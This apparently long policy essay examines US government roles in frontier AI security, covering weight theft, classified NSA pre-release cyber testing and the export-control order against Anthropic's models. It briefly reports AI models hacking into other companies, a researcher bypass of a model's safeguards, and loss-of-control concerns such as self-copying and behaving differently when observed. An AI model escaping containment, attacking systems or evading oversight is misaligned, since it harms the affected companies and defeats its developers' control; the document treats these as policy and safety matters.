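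The company has also changed its mind about network isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, was testing how much they slowed its staff, and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had done less on the physical security that such a system would need. The analysis of its August risk report also found that some of its monitoring did not yet cover every employee or every use of sensitive computers.

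An episode in the spring showed how a supplier can weaken a developer's defences. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had taken weights or reached customer data. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes what may be the same episode as a breach by an unauthorised group. Either way, Anthropic could end the misuse by cutting off access, which would have been impossible if someone had copied the weights.

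RAND's judgement about SL5 has influenced company policy. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online summary, Anthropic cited that judgement when rewriting its safety policy in February 2026 and suggested that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The new policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a company should try very hard to meet the standard it recommends to everyone else.

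Security probably varies a good deal between companies, and a thief can choose the least protected company whose model is good enough. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a C+ for safety overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI an F, though these grades do not measure protection against theft.

### What the public record proves

In the best-proven case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. While employed at Google, he took files describing the chips and software in its AI data centres. The case did not involve the weights of a frontier model.

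The distillation cases are less certain. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI each relied on their own records, which outsiders cannot fully check. Even if Anthropic's count is accurate, it does not show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. Developers also distil their own large models into smaller ones, so a cheap and capable model does not prove copying.

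Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important American AI secrets, including model weights. He draws on a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Neither the Ding conviction nor the distillation accusations confirm his claim. Citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, RAND counted one earlier case, and arguably two, in which a leading model's weights leaked permanently, but it did not attribute them to a state.

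The lack of a proven theft by a state is only weakly reassuring, because a competent intelligence service would try to leave no public trace. The case for government help therefore rests mainly on states' ability to steal AI models and research.

### What the agencies can add

Companies have a commercial reason to protect their models, but it is probably not strong enough. IFP calls this a market failure. A developer that pays for defences against Chinese state hackers risks falling behind competitors that do not, and the public would bear much of the harm from a theft.

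The agencies also have knowledge that companies cannot buy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recommends that they share intelligence about cyber threats and lessons from running secure facilities. Companies should share information too, since they are the first to see attacks on their own systems. CSET accepts that sharing some intelligence would reveal too much about its source. In those cases, a company might receive a warning without the details it needs to act, but general advice on building a secure facility would still be useful.

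Counter-espionage is a job for government because companies cannot investigate the foreign intelligence officers who recruit their employees, or search intelligence files before hiring someone. Agency staff who work against foreign intelligence services can also test a laboratory's defences more realistically than most commercial testers. RAND's requirements for SL4 include experience with foreign intelligence services.

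Hardened data centres take the longest to build. IFP proposed that the Defense Department build a pilot SL4 cluster, and that companies receive faster permits and help with energy projects in return for strong security. Companies could then profit from strong security rather than be held back by it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, proposes a national effort to reach the highest level. Builders can now work from a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

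Arnold would go further and regulate models according to how dangerous they are. Developers of low-risk models would face almost no rules. Developers of high-risk models would need government-audited data centres, federal clearances for staff and a classification system that treats both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He compares these developers' laboratories to private nuclear facilities. The comparison suits the possible damage better than the daily work, because AI laboratories offer their most sensitive product to the public over the internet and nuclear facilities do not.

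The Trump administration chose a voluntary approach. It relies on the partnerships with willing companies that the White House ordered in NSPM-11, with the NSA's AI Security Center among the agencies involved. The partners may:

- share threat intelligence and help vet staff;
- run joint exercises in which friendly experts attack a company's AI systems to find weaknesses;
- carry out security research that companies cannot do alone;
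- strengthen data centres and give technical support like that for defence contractors.

The memorandum mentions distillation as one of the threats. It sets no security level for companies to reach and does not require an independent check on whether the help works. The task also leaves out the FBI and the intelligence agencies, which outside experts wanted involved. Arnold thought an earlier proposal for the center, a security playbook in a bipartisan bill, would depend on cooperation from the FBI's counterintelligence staff. CSET wanted CAISI to explore the options alongside the intelligence agencies.

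The agencies are themselves vulnerable to theft. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security, and cites reports of losses at the NSA and the CIA. The agencies' advice is likely to improve a laboratory's defences, but a laboratory that followed all their rules could still lose its secrets.

### What protection costs

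One drawback is slower research. RAND found that SL4 requires sacrificing more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do, and its experts disagreed about how much. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought that limit was unnecessary or unworkable.

Research methods would be more burdensome to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that protecting them against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and conversation. Staff would learn only what they needed for their part of a project. These rules could also slow safety research, because someone investigating odd behaviour in a model may not know in advance which team's work explains it.

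Vetting would fall hardest on foreign staff. IFP says that most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and federal clearances are normally open only to citizens. Requiring everyone at a frontier laboratory to hold a clearance would drive out many people who pose no threat, some of them to foreign competitors. The damage would be smaller if the rule covered only those who can copy the weights. Other employees can work with a model through software that prevents them from copying it. Software can't protect research methods in this way, because researchers have to know them to use them, and this is a good reason for the agencies to concentrate on weights.

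Secrecy can also keep out people who find mistakes. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. It gave unpublished material about the report to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Under Arnold's proposal, reviewers of the most dangerous models would presumably need clearances, and officials could decide who received one. Even without classification, outside review may not happen. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust with the power to request an external review of the company's August report did not request one.

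Closer ties to the state also create a security risk. The NSA is also a spy agency, so a company that lets it test its defences reveals its weaknesses to an agency that may later want access for itself. RAND warns that model weights are significantly harder to protect in countries where intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

Commercial pressure could also affect the relationship between agencies and AI companies. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, including its rule that suppliers must not be able to disable military AI. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. A company that insisted on being able to switch off its model might therefore need a temporary exception to keep its security cooperation contracts, and officials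 could decline to renew that exception.

### Whether security only helps one side race

Critics could accept all the benefits and still object that protecting AI models and research from theft mainly protects an American lead. They could argue that the US would race with more confidence, China would see another attempt to hold it back, and both would develop AI faster.

This objection is weaker for model weights than it appears, because the thief might be a criminal group or a third country. Neither the United States nor China gains if such a thief obtains a model that can attack power grids. A developer achieves little by withholding a model it considers too dangerous to release if someone can steal it. An agreement between two governments to limit dangerous models has the same weakness, so good security at laboratories on both sides would support it.

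These security measures may also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and that benefit does not depend on who is ahead in AI development. Anthropic plans to monitor its internal work for concerning behaviour by insiders, including its own AI models. Limits on copying weights would hinder a misaligned model that tried to copy itself elsewhere, just as they would hinder a disloyal engineer.

The objection is stronger for methods. A technique that cuts the cost of training mostly helps whoever has it move faster, and keeping it secret preserves a lead without making any existing model safer. Secrecy can even hold back safety improvements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a method that trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers, which made models both more useful and better at following human intentions. Researchers published it, so developers everywhere could use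 it. The RAND team calls the question of whether to spread or restrict such broad improvements "highly contested" and leaves it open.

Protecting a company's lead also does not ensure that the company will use it to act cautiously. A developer with secure weights could spend the extra months on safety tests or on building a more powerful model. IFP's bargain, in which the government helps companies in return for commitments, could influence that choice. The government could make its help conditional, for example, on continued access for outside reviewers or on safety tests before a company uses a new model internally. NSPM-11 attaches no such conditions to its partnerships.

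## Classified testing of frontier models

Three days before he signed NSPM-11, Trump set up a procedure for the government to test powerful models before their developers release them. The procedure is in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

An earlier draft of the executive order asked developers for 90 days of access to their models, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The final order asks for up to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the change would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

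### From benchmark to release

The procedure starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers give to different models to compare the results. In a typical hacking benchmark, testers put a model inside a copy of a computer network with known weaknesses and record how far it gets. The NSA has not disclosed its tasks. The order gave three officials 60 days to develop the benchmark: the Treasury Secretary, the NSA Director (on behalf of the Secretary of War) and the head of CISA (on behalf of Homeland Security). They had to consult several others, including the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency.

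They also had to set the threshold of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes the final determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, and officials in the Department of War. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether this "determination" means setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model meets it, but no other official has the final say on either. NIST is not on this second list, so it has no formal role in deciding which models exceed the threshold.

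The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for "up to 30 days" before the day it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the partners would get the model before the public does. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a week.

Trusted partners are outside organisations that get a covered model early. The developer and federal officials choose them together. Early access is meant to let operators of important systems find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

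| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the benchmark and setting the threshold | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with the final determination left to the NSA Director | No |
| Labelling a model as covered | The NSA Director | No |
| Giving the government early access | The developer | Yes |
| Choosing trusted partners | The developer and federal officials | Yes, by staying out of the programme |
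| Releasing the model | The developer | The order requires no permission |

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained on X about the second row. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." His objection is weaker before a model's release, because the NSA can hardly test a model that its developer has not shared. After release, the agency can test the model as any customer could. The developer may never learn the result, since officials share assessments only "as appropriate" and the order gives companies no right they could enforce in court.

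The order also sets no consequence for a bad result. It rules out mandatory licensing and gives officials no instructions for when a model proves dangerous and its developer wants to release it anyway. But companies know that the government has other powers. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials used export controls in June to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. Developers may therefore not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

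### The August framework

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not publish it.

Most of what is known comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which cites people briefed on those meetings. They said a covered model must be closed, with weights that its developer keeps private. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments, with restricted access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the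 administration would take part.

They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This makes the results more accurate, because later training can add abilities that an early test would miss. But testers may then find a serious problem only when the company is nearly ready to launch and has little time to fix it.

Excluding open models leaves a large gap, because developers cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards. When Britain's AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of open and closed models, the open ones were only months behind. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators,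 lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) explains that this could mean using a service hosted by the developer, running a copy on government computers, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. He was also talking about more than testing, because the NSA wants to get the best models quickly for its own work.

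### What secrecy makes possible

A tester at the NSA may know how a foreign intelligence service breaks into power companies, or that a common type of industrial controller has an unrepaired weakness. The tester can turn that knowledge into a task and see whether a model can complete it. If the NSA published the task, it would tell attackers where to look.

Secret tests are also harder to game. Once a benchmark is public, its answers may end up in models' training data, and developers have a reason to train for the test itself. Scores can then rise faster than real ability.

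The NSA has the staff and facilities for this work. It employs people who break into foreign networks, and its computers are built to hold classified information. CAISI has much less. When CAISI signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, Jessica Ji of CSET said it lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies (Gold 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). The NSA's budget is classified, so outsiders can't easily tell how much more it can spend on testing.

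Yet CAISI was already testing frontier models. In May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* described it as the government's main hub for testing AI models and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards, which helps testers because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. Four weeks later, Trump gave the NSA Director responsibility for deciding which models were dangerous.

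CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, so secrecy alone cannot justify choosing the NSA over the civilian CAISI. The better argument for the NSA is that it knows more about attackers and has more resources. But it could share its knowledge with CAISI, and Congress could pay to rebuild CAISI.

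Collecting models and test results in one place also creates a target. The Congressional Research Service warns that hostile groups might go after the sensitive model details and threat data that federal systems would hold. The NSA is better at guarding secrets than most organisations, but some of its losses have been very damaging.

### What a cyber score leaves out

A cyber benchmark measures what a model can do when a tester asks it to attack something, while loss of control depends on what a model does unasked. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model would obey its developers or mislead them. The benchmark also leaves out biological weapons, which CAISI does have a remit to study. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift in federal policy towards security and away from the safety concerns of Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, such as aligning systems with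 human values.

Defenders of the benchmark can reply that hacking ability is closely related to loss of control, because a model that acts against its developers' intentions can do far more damage if it can break out of a closed test environment or copy itself to other computers. By the time officials finished the framework, OpenAI had confirmed that its models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic had confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. A developer whose model scored high would at least know to strengthen its containment.

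The warning may come too late. A company's staff can use a model for weeks or months before its release, so a model that escapes during development will have done so before the NSA sees the near-final version. The order lets developers ask whether models "under development" are covered, and officials could use this to test earlier, but they would also need different tests. To find out whether a model is likely to turn against its developers, testers compare how it behaves when it appears to be observed and when it doesn't, track its behavior through training, and read the records of its use inside the company.

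### Who checks the NSA

Mingyan Liu makes a more basic criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch errors. If the benchmark relied too heavily on old kinds of attack, a model that was good at a new kind would score below the threshold. The NSA would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and most of the people who might notice it cannot see the benchmark's tasks.

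The director does have to consult other officials, and an agency that defends military networks wants a benchmark that works. But all those officials work for the president, and one of them, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who implemented the order, lost his job after the November elections. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that his successor is Kirsten Davies, previously the Defense Department's chief information officer. This means a former department official now leads a White House office that might have questioned the department's judgement.

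Liu proposes using outside assessors from federally funded research centres, which are run by universities and non-profits but work mainly for the government. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Officials with clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do under the federal programme for approving cloud services. Liu admits that another layer of review would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff.

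The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Under Liu's plan, the Defense Department would choose them, and they already work with the agencies responsible for the benchmark. They would probably catch technical mistakes, but it is less clear that they would resist an NSA Director who wanted a particular answer, since their next contract might come from the same department. If they reported to a congressional committee as well as the department, they could raise disagreements with the committee.

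Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The status is valuable because a bank with early access to a covered model can start repairing its systems before its competitors get access. Without public criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are choosing the organisations that most need protection or the ones they favour. NIST could publish the kinds of organisation that qualify without revealing anything about how to attack them.

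### Thirty withheld records

Officials have kept more information secret than the order requires. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which covers procedure. When reporters asked about this in August, a White House official replied that the administration did not have to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

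The secrecy affects even people who don't want to see the test questions. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a business buying a tested model will not know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass. Allied governments do not know whether they can become trusted partners, and smaller developers do not know whether their next model might be covered.

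On 1 September the non-profit group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department, under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. That claim goes further than the text of the order, which leaves release to the developers, but outsiders cannot check whether officials follow it.

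The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld documents that came with the refusal:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- For the programme's legal authority, the government pointed to a seven-page draft of an executive order from May.
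- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

The emails begin on 25 June, so officials were apparently approving partners more than a month before they had finished the framework. The government says it is withholding the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Trusted partners therefore seem to be mainly organisations that already buy from the developers. Such a list is likely to include a large bank but may not include a rural hospital, even though the order identifies rural hospitals as needing help.

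It is reasonable to protect customer lists and the tasks in the benchmark, but withholding the framework is harder to justify because officials had already gone through it with companies. It may contain some classified details, and the government claims that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". A judge could read the seven pages in private and decide which parts to release. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

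### An agency that uses the flaws it finds

The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, which often use the same software. When the agency finds a flaw that nobody else knows about, it can tell the manufacturer, who will repair it for everyone, including foreign targets. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, which leaves Americans exposed to anyone else who finds it.

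EternalBlue is the best-known example of what can go wrong. The NSA found a flaw in how Microsoft Windows shared files, built EternalBlue to take over computers without their users clicking on anything, and kept the flaw secret for years. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA learned it had lost the tool and warned the company. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue on the internet. In May, a criminal program called WannaCry used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and disrupting British hospitals. NotPetya, a Russian military attack on Ukraine that spread around the world, used it in June. Many victims had not installed Microsoft's fix, but they would have had years longer to do so if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

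The government already had a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. It is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its rules in November 2017. An agency that discovers an unknown flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, and other agencies say whether they have an interest in it. A board that includes the Treasury, State, Commerce and Homeland Security departments then weighs the flaw's value for spying against the danger to the software's users. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot. The public does not learn how many flaws the government keeps.

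Frontier models could overwhelm this procedure, because Mythos can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and the board considers flaws one at a time. NSA staff could also be using a new model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners have it, and every serious flaw they found would raise the same choice as EternalBlue. They may also want the model for operations. Joshua Rudd, the general who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, has started a task force to put commercial models on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Most of the task force's technical expertise will come from the NSA's AI Security Center, which also has orders to help companies protect their models.

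However, the NSA does report serious flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a dangerous one in Windows and publicly took credit. The NSA also has less reason to keep flaws secret as models improve. Anthropic has estimated that tools like Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months. If so, foreign intelligence services and criminals will soon find many of the flaws that the NSA might want to keep secret, so those flaws will be useful to it for less time. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with help from the NSA and CISA, to find flaws and coordinate repairs.

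However, the order does not require the NSA to send the clearinghouse what it finds during a test. Developers could ask for such a rule, because the order says their models should come with appropriate limits on "use". They could insist that any flaw a borrowed model finds go to the software's manufacturer unless the board decides otherwise within a few days. The framework may already contain a rule like this, but its seven pages are secret.

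### What open tests can add

Handing the tests to a civilian body would not automatically make them public. The Congressional Research Service points out that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. But a government can publish useful results without publishing the test tasks, as Britain does with its cyber tests. The NSA could disclose how many models it has tested, what broad kinds of attack it tried and how many models exceeded the threshold.

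In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, released the results of covert tests of four chatbots. Covert testers use a product as ordinary customers would, so the company cannot prepare a special version or watch the session more closely than usual. If the testers publish their method, critics can repeat the test and the company can dispute it.

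Covert testing cannot replace what the NSA does. It can only examine products that are already available, and a refusal does not show what the underlying model could do for someone who had stolen its weights or removed its filters. A few conversations are also weak evidence of how often a safeguard fails, and a company may change its product the following week. But if a developer promises the NSA that it will block certain requests, GAO could check whether the version on sale blocks them, which a test before release cannot do.

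## Legal powers to enforce limits on AI

Testing alone does not stop a dangerous model. Trump's Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to block a release, and Congress has passed no general AI statute that does. But the executive branch has older security powers, some of which it can use within hours. This speed is the main argument for giving the agencies a part in enforcement, since a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day and a bill can take years to pass.

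### Five existing powers

Congress wrote these laws for other purposes, and each has its own trigger.

| Power | What triggers it | What officials can compel | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls (Export Control Reform Act, 2018) | Goods, software or technology going to a foreign country or person | A licence before any transfer, which Commerce can refuse | The company or someone else it harms, mainly by arguing that officials exceeded their authority |
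| Defense Production Act (1950) | A need that the president ties to national defence | Priority for government orders, and answers to surveys of an industry | Companies, in federal court |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A declared emergency over an unusual threat from abroad | An end to dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Anyone it harms, in federal court |
| Foreign investment review | A foreigner buying control of an American company, or certain smaller stakes | Changes to the deal, or its cancellation | The parties can contest the procedure, but not the president's final decision |
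| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) | Evidence that someone intentionally broke into a computer or damaged it | Prison and fines, after the event | The defendant, before a judge and jury |

All of these powers are hardest to apply to an accident within the United States. For example, an American company with American investors might train a model that breaks into computers nobody told it to attack.

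Prosecutors would struggle to hold an AI company criminally responsible for a break-in by its models. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, points out that a person who did what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July would have committed a felony. But a model can't stand trial, so prosecutors would have to prove that somebody at the company intended the break-in. Carelessness would not be enough.

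The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, could act only if a foreign investor bought into an AI company, in which case it could make security measures a condition of the deal. Officials can use emergency powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 only against a threat that comes largely from abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether they could use these powers to restrict foreign access to a model, and finds the legal basis weaker than that of export controls. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

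The Defense Production Act comes closer to providing a power to limit AI, because it does not require foreign involvement. Congress passed it during the Korean War so that the government could put its own orders ahead of other customers'. In 2023 Biden used the act's survey power to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests, a requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. A president could use the act again to get information about a dangerous model, but using it to stop a company from building one would stretch the act's purpose, which is to increase production for national defence.

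Export controls are also poorly suited to the accident, because the danger would not depend on the users' nationality. But frontier developers have foreign customers and staff, so an order restricting foreigners' access can disrupt the whole business.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department showed this in June, when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one Anthropic model. Anthropic released both on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans, whom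 the order did not cover.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' disagreement about how serious this was. David Sacks said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that the government used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

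Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it repeated the exploit with eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company has an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders with access to those models and the Amazon report could check it. The government has published no comparable evidence.

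Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either version. This ended what *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned the next day, so the order accounts for its entire suspension. Anthropic has given no other reason for it.

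Before the release, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Officials obtained the filter and these commitments without a new law or a court case.

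It is less clear that they needed to shut the model down to get it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and named CAISI as the department's assessor. Yet Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order, though they may have reached that view after the order went out.

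### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce does not have to invite public comment first. Kessler told the committee that Commerce also does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He confirmed that other departments did not review the June letter (S&P Global, 2026).

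Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal grounds that the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it knows of no precedent for extending such a restriction to every foreigner in every country.

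A more basic doubt is whether anything left the country. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer never receives the weights or the source code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export law, which suggests that most members thought existing law did not cover it. The bill has not become law.

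Commerce could reply that access eventually gives away the technology through distillation. The essay in Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because, under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the finished form of an ordinary program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's national security division, was somewhat more favorable to the government and called its authority "plausible". A court might have settled the question after an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim that Fable 5 was "integral" to its platform. Commerce lifted the order a week after the suit was filed, which probably left a judge with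 little to decide.

Officials could have used export law more predictably. Under a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, developers would have needed a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* puts the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Developers could therefore have worked out in advance whether the rule covered them. But the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Even if enforced, the rule would not have stopped customers from using Fable 5, because it covered the export of weights but not remote use.

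### What chip controls have achieved

Export officials have much more experience with chips, and their record shows how well they can enforce a limit over several years. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations by November 2026. Prosecutors allege that they smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips. The Commerce Department also claims that penalties across all export cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration, although a few very large settlements could account for much of the increase.

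Some of the cases are substantial. Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* describes a network that allegedly replaced the labels on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", before shipping them to China. One company owner pleaded guilty. Jay Clayton, who now leads the Super Intelligence Force, announced charges in another case when he was US attorney in Manhattan. In a Department of Justice statement, he described "a tangled web of lies" behind the diversion of AI servers to Chinese customers.

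Arrests are a poor measure of success, because they can rise when enforcement improves or when smuggling grows. Policy has also been inconsistent. On the day the department announced the Sandkyan case, Trump said he would let selected Chinese customers buy H200s. The commerce secretary said China had bought none of the newly permitted chips by April 2026.

The slowest case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that Commerce began investigating in 2024. In June 2025, agents inspected its site and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. But Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. An outside investigation estimated that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys the law, and Nvidia says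 it had Commerce's permission for the shipments.

Export law lets Commerce act very quickly, but only if senior officials want it to. The department had restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, but it did not put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection. They were its first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and Democrats are looking into whether Nvidia influenced the investigation.

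Enforcement also takes a lot of people. The Sandkyan case alone involved Commerce and Homeland Security investigators in Dallas and FBI agents in New York and Washington, according to a Department of Justice announcement. The export bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked at the July hearing whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

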